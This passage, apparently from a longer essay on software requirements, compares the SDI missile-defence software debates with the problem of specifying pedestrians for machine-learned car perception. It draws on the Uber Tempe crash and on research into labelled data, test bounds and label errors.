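Safeguard is a closer precedent than the telephone network because its developers, like SDI's, had to plan for an attack nobody had seen. Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for Safeguard's software, advised both the Eastport panel and the Office of Technology Assessment. He traced the system's ancestry to the gun directors of the Second World War, which aimed anti-aircraft guns. One of them, the M-9, eventually achieved a 90% success rate against V-1 flying bombs. A series of Nike interceptor missiles followed, and then Sentinel, Safeguard's immediate predecessor. The mission typically changed somewhat from one system to the next, but engineers replaced only one or two components each time.

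This history supports the panel's view that people can build missile defences without waiting for final requirements. Safeguard's software was also easier to correct than Parnas's account of military programming might suggest. When tests of the prototype showed that the designers had prepared for the wrong set of faults, they changed the set in a few weeks, affecting perhaps 10% of the operational code. They could do this because they had planned from the start for the software to detect and respond to faults.

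In both cases the corrections came from experience with real equipment or real targets. The faults were in Safeguard's own equipment, which the developers had at hand, and the M-9 achieved its success rate against real flying bombs. The last few systems in the series were never used in battle. Safeguard's developers installed a test version at the Kwajalein missile range in the Pacific, where it faced one or two missiles at a time.

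Safeguard also had less to recognise. Its designers meant it to distinguish warheads from aircraft, satellites, meteors and the aurora, but not from the kinds of decoy the Office of Technology Assessment expected attackers to have within 10 to 20 years. Requirements are easier to keep stable when they leave out the objects the enemy is most likely to change.

### The limits of a simulated attack

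For SDI, simulation would have to provide much of the testing that real flying bombs had provided for the M-9. The Eastport Study Group thought that simulation of unprecedented thoroughness could largely but not completely replace traditional testing. Some simulators would run large numbers of battles quickly to compare strategies. Others would model individual sensors and weapons in detail, or work in real time with satellites already in orbit, sending them artificial readings and calculating the effects of their shots. "Red teams", groups playing the enemy, would devise the attacks.

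A simulator of this sort keeps a map of the battle, with the position and properties of every object. Each simulated sensor receives a partial and distorted version of the map, the battle management software responds, and the simulator works out which shots hit. Developers may find that the software is too slow for 10,000 objects, or that two battle groups are each waiting for a message from the other. But if the people who wrote the simulator believe that balloons cool quickly, the balloons on the map will cool quickly, whether or not real ones do, and a program that discards cooling objects will do well no matter how many battles are simulated.

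A good red team might think of the heaters, and the panel's method would then succeed, because the prototype would fail in the simulator instead of in a war. But the red team has to think of the heaters and guess how well they would work, and the Soviet designers could use an idea that the red team hadn't considered.

The panel knew that simulators could be wrong, so it recommended building several, comparing their results, and having independent groups check each one. But it wanted all of them to use the same abstractions and models, so that similar inputs would give similar results. Agreement between two simulators would then be some evidence that their programmers had not made coding errors, but very little evidence about how balloons behave. The usual way to validate a simulation is to check whether its predictions come true, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought this would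 be particularly difficult for a nuclear battle against unknown countermeasures.

Iteration works much better when the people or objects that the requirements describe can respond to the prototype. The students at the University of California, Los Angeles could have shown an early version of their employment system to job-seekers, who would soon have told them what was missing. To find the gaps in their prototype, the developers of a missile defence would have to rely on colleagues playing the role of the Soviet Union.

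### The 1988 assessment

Charles Seitz, who had edited much of the Eastport report, and Parnas both served on the advisory panel for the 1988 study, but the Office of Technology Assessment alone was responsible for its findings. The findings on software were closer to Parnas's position. The agency judged that the system would have "a significant probability" of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure, by what it admitted was an arbitrary threshold, as a loss of at least 90% of expected performance, so that a defence designed to stop 10,000 warheads would stop 1,000 or fewer.

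The judgement came from comparing SDI with large systems that people trust, not from a calculation. Such systems usually have a long history of use and abuse, a predictable environment, failures that do little harm, stable requirements and well-understood predecessors. Unlike the telephone network, which had all of these, SDI had none. Trusted systems also tend to have a simple design and a disciplined development process, but SDI's design was too undeveloped for the agency to judge it on either.

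In January 1987 the agency held a workshop for people who had developed large systems, including Safeguard and telephone exchanges. The participants agreed unanimously that software development for SDI should not start until there was a clear statement of the requirements. This only partly conflicts with the Eastport plan, because the agency accepted that some details could wait and the Eastport prototypes were supposed to help produce that statement. But the agency pointed out that if the requirements for a component could not be written, the specification for its software could not be written either.

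The assessment also identified a limit to continuous revision. Eventually, changes to a complex program introduce more errors than they remove, and the developers have to stop and write new software. Soviet decisions would partly determine how often SDI's software had to change. The agency therefore thought that the software's useful life would depend on how well its developers had understood the requirements at the start. Revision could make up for some early ignorance, but too many changes would mean having to replace the software.

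SDIO officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They pointed out that the services had deployed other weapons, such as the Minuteman missile, without testing the complete system. The organisation also invested heavily in experiments. By June 1987 it had spent, or planned to spend, about $276 million on battle management contracts, including $117.5 million for experimental systems, mainly simulations and studies of possible designs.

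### What "significant probability" meant

Some newspapers reported that the agency expected SDI to fail. The agency's director, John Gibbons, and the SDIO's director, General James Abrahamson, responded with a joint letter to the *Washington Post*. Holmes quotes them as writing that "significant probability" was not the same as "likelihood", and took this to mean that failure was theoretically possible but remote.

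The newspapers and Holmes both claimed more than the agency had. Its printed assessment does not support the word "remote", because it explains a significant probability as "one large enough to take seriously". A failure with a one-in-ten chance of happening would be unlikely in the ordinary sense, but few people would call that chance remote if the failure let thousands of warheads through. The agency gave no figure, and it argued that nobody had a way to measure the dependability of such software in advance.

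### The Heritage Foundation's rebuttal

The defence consultant Robert Jarrell gave a fuller reply a year later in the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989). He argued that the critics had imagined one huge program on a central computer, whereas the SDIO had adopted the Eastport panel's decentralised approach. His main example was Brilliant Pebbles, a proposal for thousands of small satellites, each with its own computer, that would destroy missiles by colliding with them shortly after launch. Jarrell cited private estimates that Brilliant Pebbles would need only 700,000 lines of code, compared with the 100 million that some critics had predicted for SDI.

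The Office of Technology Assessment had considered decentralisation. It agreed that less coordination might make software more dependable, but it expected the individual parts to become more complicated. If battle groups do not share tracking data, each must follow more objects and may have to tell warheads from decoys on its own.

Brilliant Pebbles avoids some of this by attacking before the missile releases its decoys. Its designers need to know what a burning rocket looks like, and a rocket is much harder to disguise than a warhead. The attacker can still respond, for instance with rockets that burn out in 60 to 100 seconds instead of about five minutes. Holmes replied that such rockets would take years and billions of dollars to build, and would carry fewer warheads. This is a fair point against the idea that an enemy can change anything at will, because some of the facts in K are expensive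 to alter. A sensible design would rely on those facts, but it would still depend on a forecast of what the Soviet Union was willing to pay for.

Jarrell also defended simulation. He thought that realistic tests were possible because a computer cannot distinguish simulated inputs from those of a real attack. That is true, but the tests are realistic only if the simulated inputs resemble the ones an attack would produce. He cited Delta 180, an SDIO experiment of September 1986. Its software, about a million lines written in six months, guided one object into another in space at the first attempt. This is impressive evidence about programming but weak evidence about requirements, because the SDIO planned the whole encounter and no enemy was trying to disrupt it.

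Finally, Jarrell compared SDI with nuclear missiles, as the panel had, and accused the critics of a double standard. He was right that governments rely on weapons without complete proof that they work. But an offensive missile flies to a target its crew already knows, so a test flight is quite similar to a real one. How closely an SDI test resembled a real attack would depend on choices the enemy had not yet made.

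### What became of SDI

No battle settled the dispute. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the programme's goal to protection against limited strikes, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles. The United States later deployed a small number of interceptors against long-range missiles, but it never built Brilliant Pebbles or the defence against a massive Soviet attack that SDI's planners had in mind.

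## Why can nobody write a complete definition of a pedestrian for a machine?

Nobody has written a rule that determines, for every possible camera image, whether it shows a pedestrian. This is true even though an automated car has no enemy comparable to the attacker who put heaters in the balloons. Pedestrians do not change their appearance to defeat the car, and engineers can photograph as many of them as they like. The main requirement (R), that the car must not hit people, is also clear enough.

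*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) gives the pedestrian as an example of a concept that is hard to specify. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey from the University of York, calls the concept "inherently unspecifiable".

### From people to pixels

A specification (S) has to refer to the system's own inputs, which for a camera are pixels. A typical car camera produces about 1.2 million of them 30 times a second. Suppose a programmer defines a pedestrian as an upright shape one to two metres tall, with a head above the shoulders and two legs below. The programmer must then define "head" and "legs" in terms of pixels. The definition also leaves out wheelchair users, toddlers, and anyone whose legs are behind a parked car, and it includes statues and life-sized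 advertisements. The programmer can add a clause for each of these, but other cases, such as a person crossing the road in a carnival costume, will need more clauses.

Some of the difficulty is that the concept has no clear boundary. People may disagree about whether someone riding a skateboard or wheeling a bicycle is a pedestrian. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) describes "pedestrian" as a socially constructed concept with no agreed definition. A company could make its own ruling on such cases, but it would still have no rule for recognising the clear ones. People seldom argue about what a handwritten seven is, for example, but it is difficult to state formally which patterns of ink are sevens, as *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* points out (a California Institute of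 Technology thesis chapter adapted from papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray).

The same chapter expresses a car's duty at a crosswalk in formal logic. Slightly simplified, one of its rules is:

always (object = pedestrian and car in last cell before crosswalk → speed = 0)

The road consists of numbered cells, so "last cell" has an exact meaning, and so does "speed = 0". With these terms, an engineer can prove properties of the car's controller. But the logic does not define "pedestrian", so the proof holds only if some other component has already identified the object correctly.

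The rule "pass no more than 2% of decoys" had a similar defect, because no input identified which objects were decoys. But nobody could have checked the program's answers on Soviet decoys before a war, whereas almost any adult can point out the people in a photograph of a street. Engineers can therefore reliably check individual answers about pedestrians, even though they cannot write down the rule that produces them. In the terms used for SDI, they know the requirement and can observe the world, but they lack a definition to put inside S.

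People can sometimes write part of a definition. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe proposals for partial specifications, which might, for example, represent a person as a jointed wireframe. A car that did without the concept of a pedestrian and braked for every solid object would stop for harmless debris, and it would have no basis for predicting where an object will go next. A careful driver treats a child at the kerb very differently from a parked van, even though both are solid and stationary.

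### Operating conditions and scenarios

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies, in seven groups, between December 2021 and April 2022. The practitioners included system architects, test engineers, data scientists and safety specialists. The researchers recruited them through open calls to the Swedish car industry and personal contacts, so the study is better evidence of what the difficulties are than of how common they are.

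One participant said it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements" by the classical method of stating them first and breaking them down step by step. Others did break requirements down, but found this much harder to do for the learned components. Practitioners instead relied heavily on two other kinds of description.

An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself, such as the roads, weather, speeds and times of day. It reduces the domain knowledge (K) the engineers need. If the car drives only in daylight, they don't have to know what pedestrians look like at night. SDI's designers could not have limited their task this way, because the attacker would have chosen the conditions.

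The car must then detect when it is leaving its ODD, which the practitioners found difficult. A car that may not drive in fog needs to detect fog, and if a learned component does this, it will make mistakes too, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns. An ODD also restricts only what the operator controls, so children may still run into the road even if a company keeps its cars off the motorway.

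Scenarios describe particular situations within an ODD, such as a right turn across an occupied crosswalk. Engineers use them to decide what data to collect and what to test, but struggle to know when the list is complete. One participant asked whether to define coverage for children by their size in the image, their surroundings, or something else. The team needed enough variety as well as enough children. Rare cases are also hard to find. Another participant described having to search through recordings for frames with animals.

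Engineers sometimes learn from testing what they want the car to do, as well as what it can do. One participant expected to begin with rough requirements and "discover and learn exactly how we want to behave" through real-world tests. Parnas had similarly described needing to play with a system before making decisions about it. So the car's requirement is clear only in outline. "Do not hit people" does not settle how long a car should wait for someone standing at the kerb looking at a phone.

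### Targets for errors

Without a definition, engineers can still state how often the component's answers must agree with a person's. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked through an example. They began with a requirement for the whole vehicle, that it stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and an ODD of British roads in daylight. From these they derived targets for the component that finds pedestrians in the camera's images:

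- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify the pedestrians on or close to it.
- It must not miss any of them in more than one frame in five.
- It must place each of them within 50 centimetres of their true position.

They chose 50 metres as the distance a car travelling at 60 km/h needs to stop comfortably if it slows by about 20 km/h each second. By the usual formula, braking at that rate takes only about 25 metres, so their figure leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, before braking has to begin. They allowed some missed frames because the camera takes 30 frames a second and the next component ignores changes that last for only one frame.

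These targets are measurable, and people can dispute the braking distance. The team then wrote 14 requirements for the data, several of which are much vaguer. One calls for a "sufficient range of pedestrians" without saying what would be sufficient. Even so, the list helped the team find faults in the public road videos they had used for training. The videos showed no British crossings and nobody with an umbrella, and most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. On a standard measure that averages over different rates of false alarms, the trained detector missed 29% of pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels.

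Engineers need a target for false reports as well as for misses, because a component that reported a pedestrian in every part of every image would miss nobody. They measure misses with recall, the share of real pedestrians that the component finds, and false reports with precision, the share of its reports that are correct. One of the practitioners asked whether 100% recall would be good enough if precision were 50%, meaning that half of the reported pedestrians did not exist.

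The answer depends on what the car does with the detector's reports. The Caltech chapter combines a detector's error rates with a model of the car's controller to calculate the probability that the car will obey its rules. Even in simple examples, the detector with the highest recall for pedestrians did not necessarily make the whole system safer. The rules forbid stopping for no reason as well as failing to stop, so false alarms can also make the car break them. Recall also counts every missed pedestrian equally, although missing someone 20 metres ahead is usually more dangerous than missing someone on a distant pavement.

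### What 3,000 successes prove

Suppose engineers show a detector 3,000 pedestrians and it finds them all. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest miss rate that would still give such a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001

The test therefore gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 0.1%. For any large number of trials without a miss, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

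Independent trials are hard to obtain. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames are 100 seconds of video and may show only a few people. A detector that recognises someone in one frame will probably recognise the same person in the next, so the test amounts to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the sample. Suppose all 3,000 pedestrians wore ordinary clothes, but 1% of those the car meets in use are in bulky costumes, and the detector misses half of these. If it misses 0.1% of the others, its overall miss rate is:

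0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%

This is six times the bound, and the test would not reveal it. Random sampling from real streets is better, but it can still miss failures that affect rare groups. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is wheeling a bicycle across the road, a random sample of 3,000 pedestrians will contain about three of them. A detector that misses half of them but detects everyone else still has a 22% chance of a perfect score.

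Car makers need rates much lower than 0.1%. One participant in the Swedish study gave the example of a top-level requirement that a car collide with an object no more than once in a billion hours. A company that relied only on test driving would need about three billion hours without a collision to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would take more than 340 years.

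Engineers therefore divide the target between components. Another participant described using different sensors and algorithms in parallel, so that they were very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. As with Parnas's relay satellites, such backups help much less if a single cause can make them all fail. Two detectors trained on the same photographs, for example, may both miss a pedestrian in a costume that the photographs didn't include.

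The National Academies propose, as part of their remedy, a novelty detector that raises an alarm when the input is unlike anything in the training data. To estimate how well it works, engineers leave some unusual objects out of the training data and check whether the detector flags them. But the estimate holds only if those objects are representative of the unfamiliar ones the system will meet in use, and the National Academies acknowledge that nobody can test this before deployment. SDI's planners had the same difficulty with unknown decoys, though a car maker can at least retrain the component after each surprise.

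### Human sight as a standard

Hu and colleagues found a way to use human judgement in a requirement without first defining a pedestrian. They argue that if a change to an image would make no difference to what a person sees in it, it should make no difference to the component. For example, a person can still recognise a pedestrian in a photograph after someone adds a little noise (random variation in the pixels) or tilts the picture slightly.

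Their requirement specifies a mathematical transformation of the image, a range of strengths for that transformation, and what must happen to each output. Some outputs must stay the same, while others must change with the image. For example, if the transformation moves a pedestrian to the left, the box that the component draws around the pedestrian must move left by the same amount.

To set the range for noise, the team added increasingly strong noise to a street photograph. After each increase, they used an algorithm based on research into human vision to judge whether a person could see the difference. For this photograph, the change remained invisible up to a variance (a measure of the noise's strength) of 0.067. The requirement was then precise enough to test. At any variance from 0 to 0.067, the component had to detect the same objects as it did without the added noise.

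They tried this on YOLOv4, a leading object detector at the time. It failed when the noise had a variance of 0.001, less than a sixtieth of the permitted maximum. The detector mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original picture.

The second change shows how limited the requirement is. Finding the car was an improvement, but it violated the requirement because the outputs were supposed to stay the same. A detector that missed a pedestrian at every level of noise would meet it. The requirement is therefore useful only alongside a test of whether the answer on the original image is right. According to the paper, such tests can show that a component violates the requirement but cannot prove that it always meets it. The paper's own test also covered only one photograph and used a model of human vision in place of human observers.

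The method works only for changes that someone can write as a mathematical transformation, which is fairly easy for noise, rotation and brightness. Hu and colleagues left changes of clothing and shadows across part of an object for future work. These are much closer to the cases that made "pedestrian" hard to define. People can see that someone in a dinosaur costume is still a person, but no formula turns every ordinary coat into every possible costume.

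### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was wheeling a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

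The car was within the conditions Uber had set for tests in the area. These allowed speeds of up to 45 mph on mapped urban and rural roads, by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software then changed its mind about her repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
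| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Two design rules made these changes dangerous. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. It also predicted movement partly from the type of object. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane, and it treated anything classified as "other" as stationary. It assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only if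 it had continually classified that person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one, which the NTSB attributed to her crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

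The car had detected her early enough to stop. It was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. The missing definition of a pedestrian probably contributed, since a person wheeling a bicycle fits neither "pedestrian" nor "bicycle" neatly. But the design also relied on the false assumption that people on foot cross at crosswalks. Anyone who had walked through a city could have corrected that assumption, unlike ignorance of a Soviet decoy.

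The requirements were only one cause of the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, the place where Herzberg crossed, and the state's weak oversight. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars to a single safety driver less than five months before the crash.

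Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. Keeping the history makes a wrong label less harmful without requiring a better definition of a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a background document from the investigation, Uber ran the crash data through its revised software and reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber ran this simulation itself and already knew the details of the crash.

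Two years after the crash, Gauerhof and colleagues also assumed that pedestrians would cross only at the crossing. They said they did this to keep their example simple. Readers of their requirements can see the assumption and reject it, much as the A-7's maintainers rejected most of the list they were shown.

### Standards and current practice

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, did not address learned models when Gauerhof and colleagues were writing. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Tempe is a good example. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles and covers safety requirements for AI components and their data. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to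 build a safety case that supports every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. None of these standards provides a rule for finding a pedestrian in an image, so developers have to set their own requirements and justify them.

Developers do not yet have a settled method for doing this. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found no generally accepted formal definition of robustness, and few ways to judge whether a dataset is complete enough. They also criticised two guides from York that Hawkins had helped to write, because neither explains in detail how to structure safety requirements for a learned component or how to decide whether those requirements are adequate.

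The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because training tends to reduce accuracy in rare cases to improve it in common ones. They recommended setting a separate accuracy target for each scenario, with lower error rates where a mistake would do more harm. They also suggested that several teams write the requirements independently and compare the results. Agreement would be a good sign, although teams that shared a mistaken assumption about crosswalks could agree on the wrong requirements.

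They also recommended designing the rest of the vehicle on the assumption that recognition will sometimes fail. A car that cannot identify something 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach until it can see better. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should leave a very large margin around it. Uber's software, by contrast, predicted that an object it could not identify would stay where it was.

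## Can a set of labelled examples serve as a specification?

Engineers who cannot define a pedestrian can still collect photographs of streets and pay people to mark the pedestrians in them. The marked photographs can partly replace a written specification (S), because they give the training program examples of the answers the developers want. They can replace it completely only if they also determine the right answers for photographs that nobody has marked.

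### Data as part of the specification

A working group from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the French railway company SNCF and other organisations studied how to certify systems with learned components. In the group's white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) try to define "pedestrian" with a dictionary. Merriam-Webster's definition is "a person going on foot", which excludes anyone in a wheelchair. A car maker that wants to protect wheelchair users too can write "person" instead, but the dictionary defines that as "human", which is no easier to find in an image. Each definition replaces one word with another, never with something a camera measures.

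The group acknowledges that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It therefore suggests that training data can complete a written specification, and that for some functions the data may be the only specification available. Engineers should then hold a dataset to the same standards as any other specification, including correctness, consistency and completeness.

Completeness is the hardest of these to check because a collection of photographs, unlike the A-7's tables, has no structure that exposes gaps. Delseny and colleagues want engineers to assess the data against the system's specification. But if the data are part of that specification, the engineers also need another standard, such as a written description of the operating conditions. Even then, the group accepts that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose make-up is unknown.

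### Ten light beams

A small example shows how much a set of labels leaves open. Suppose the lift company replaces its doorway camera with ten light beams, one above another. Each beam is either broken or unbroken, so the sensor has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible readings. Staff record 200 different readings and label 160 "occupied" and 40 "clear". Some clear readings include one or two broken beams, because dirt can block a beam when nobody is there.

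The other 824 readings have no labels. A program could give either answer to each of them, so 2⁸²⁴ functions, or about 10²⁴⁸, fit all the labels. One more label would halve that number, but even if only one reading were left unlabelled, two functions would still fit.

Most of these functions are absurd, and a test would expose them. Suppose staff pick 50 of the remaining readings at random, label them, and use them only for testing. A function that is wrong on half of the 824 has practically no chance of a perfect score. But about five billion billion functions are wrong on exactly eight readings, and each has a 60% chance of passing. A perfect score means that few errors are likely to remain, but it doesn't show which readings they affect.

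Real test examples are also rarely a random choice from all possible inputs. They usually come from the same situations as the training examples. Suppose that whenever staff recorded someone in the doorway, the person's feet broke the lowest beam and the body broke at least two others. In the clear readings, the lowest beam was unbroken and dirt blocked no more than two of the rest. Two simple rules then fit every label:

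- The doorway is occupied if the lowest beam is broken.
- The doorway is occupied if at least three beams are broken.

The rules disagree on 476 of the 824 unlabelled readings. If a small dog breaks only the lowest beam, the first rule keeps the doors open and the second lets them close. If someone outside holds a large bag through the doorway at waist height, the first rule lets the doors close on the bag and the second keeps them open. More recordings of people walking through would not help the company choose between the rules.

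Instead, the training method determines which rule is learned. A decision tree, which sorts examples by testing one condition at a time, can separate these labels with a single test of the lowest beam, and would stop there. A method that could only count broken beams would arrive at the second rule. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook from Carnegie Mellon University, explains that all training methods balance fitting the data against keeping the rule simple. But the simplest rule for one method may not be the simplest for another. The lift's owner normally wouldn't help choose the method, and would have no reason to suspect that the choice affected dogs and bags.

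Carnegie Mellon University's *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, a set of slides for the course that goes with the book, describes a small neural network trained to distinguish images of stars from images of moons. In its training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images of this kind correctly, but images with the shapes in other positions showed that it had learned where the shapes were, not what they looked like. A person would have assumed that shape was what mattered, but the labels fit either rule. The slides also repeat a well-known story, which they warn may not be authentic, about a tank detector that learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

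### Fifty networks from the same photographs

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, measured the effect of this freedom on full-sized networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and the order of the photographs it receives.

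On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged about 76% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one to another. When the researchers tested them on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. The copies had learned rules that worked about equally well on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, and an arbitrary number had determined which rule each copy learned.

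The team found the same pattern in networks that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. Copies that performed almost equally well on the usual test varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. This is more worrying than the pixelation result because a clinic may well buy a different camera.

The experiments show two separate problems. The fall in accuracy from 76% to 20% shows that the classifiers handled unfamiliar images poorly. All 50 copies did badly on pixelated photographs, so choosing the best of them would not have produced a usable classifier. The spread between copies shows how much of their behaviour the data and the ordinary test left undetermined. Better training can reduce both problems. When the team repeated the test with a larger network first trained on some 300 million other images, the copies averaged about 55% on the pixelated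 photographs and differed by less than a point.

Developers now often start from much larger models trained on a great deal of the text and images on the internet. Kästner remarks that for large language models it is increasingly difficult to imagine an input outside the training data. Such broad training probably leaves fewer situations wholly unfamiliar to the model, but it also makes it harder to list the ones a test has missed. He still warns that accuracy in use is often much lower than in developers' own tests, partly because the test data do not represent the people and equipment the system will encounter.

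### The trained model as a specification

Kästner suggests that one can instead regard the trained model itself as the specification, which the training program has derived from data. In ordinary projects, requirements engineers interview people, generalise from what they hear and write a specification, which programmers then turn into code. Machine learning also generalises, from examples to a rule, which standard tools then turn into a running program with little further work. He therefore compares training to requirements engineering rather than to programming.

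In the ten-beam example, this view fills the gap that the labels left. The trained function gives an answer for all 1,024 readings, so it is a complete specification, and the running program will meet it unless the tools contain a fault. Verification becomes almost trivial, and everything depends on validation, which checks whether these answers are the ones people need.

An experienced lift engineer could do that check for the beams by reading a printout of all 1,024 answers and noticing what happens to dogs and bags. Nobody could print the table for a camera with over a million pixels, let alone read it. Nor could anyone deduce from the network's parameters and the domain knowledge (K) that the car will not hit people, which is what Zave and Jackson require of a specification. Kästner himself says that most learned models are hard for people to interpret, and that this arguably makes them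 harder to validate than ordinary requirements.

If the labelled data are the specification, verification means checking that the program gives the labelled answers. But a program can pass this check by memorising the answers. In Kästner's example, a model for diagnosing cancer might memorise every scan in its training data and get them all right, yet be useless for other patients. Developers also accept models that fail the check, which few would do if they really treated the data as the specification. A function that calculates the next day's date has a bug if it gets a single date wrong, but a model that is right on 90% of its test examples might be pretty good.

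*Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports that Berry thinks the specification consists of the measures used to evaluate the component, the acceptable values for those measures, and the facts about the context that justify those values. The targets for misses and false alarms in pedestrian detection are a specification of this kind. On this view, labelled examples are test material, and developers still have to establish that they have chosen the right measures.

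A confusion matrix, a table that compares a model's answers with the true ones, shows why that choice matters. In an example from the Carnegie Mellon University slides, a model sorts 164 patients into Grade 5 cancer, Grade 3 cancer and benign, and is right about 116 of them, or 71%. But it labels five of the 18 patients with Grade 5 cancer as benign. The accuracy figure gives each of these mistakes the same weight as a false alarm about a harmless growth. The labels record each patient's condition, not which mistakes would do the most harm, so somebody has to decide that separately and write it down.

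### Instructions, categories and sampling plans

Developers who start with examples to avoid writing requirements soon have to write some for the annotators who label them. Annotators marking pedestrians need to know whether to include people in wheelchairs, dismounted cyclists, and faces on posters. If the instructions don't cover a case, each annotator will decide it alone, and the training data may contain both answers. A car maker that follows Delseny and colleagues in replacing "pedestrian" with "person" would have to change a line in these instructions and probably relabel many photographs.

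Developers can write annotation instructions even where they cannot write a definition in pixels, because annotators already know what a wheelchair looks like. The developers only have to settle the doubtful cases, and the annotators can recognise the others by sight. The instructions may therefore be the only written record of what the company means by a pedestrian, and anyone reviewing the system for safety should ask to see them.

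The list of categories is another written decision, and it determines which distinctions the component can make. The NTSB's account of Uber's software, for example, mentions no category for a person wheeling a bicycle. Without one, Uber's annotators would have had to put each such person in a category that did not quite fit, or mark the person and the bicycle separately, however many photographs the company had collected.

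Annotators also make mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller examined the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels, then paid people online to check them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, and at least 6% in ImageNet. These are minimum figures because people checked only the labels that the models had flagged.

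With 6% of the labels wrong, a classifier that always gave the right answer would score 94%. Any classifier that scored 97% must be reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes. Developers comparing two good models could therefore choose the worse one. The findings also count against treating labels as the specification in a strict sense. Calling a label wrong requires comparing it with something else, in this case the judgement of people who looked at the example again. That judgement is closer to what the developers wanted, which the labels record imperfectly.

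A sampling plan is a written statement of which examples to collect and how many of each. Delseny and colleagues recommend deciding what the data are for, preparing a plan, and then evaluating it. They describe simple random sampling, in which every case has the same chance of selection, and stratified sampling, which divides the population into groups and samples each in proportion to its size. Experts may also choose the examples by judgement, and they are then responsible for the quality of the sample.

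These technical matters affect whom the system protects. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair. Training minimises the average loss over all the examples, and wheelchair users make up only 0.2% of a faithful sample, so a detector could miss every one of them and still find 99.8% of pedestrians. The team could add photographs of wheelchair users, but the data would then no longer match the street, and the detector might report more wheelchairs that are not there. How many to add is a question about the requirement (R), and collecting more photographs at random will not answer it.

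### Requirements that people already knew

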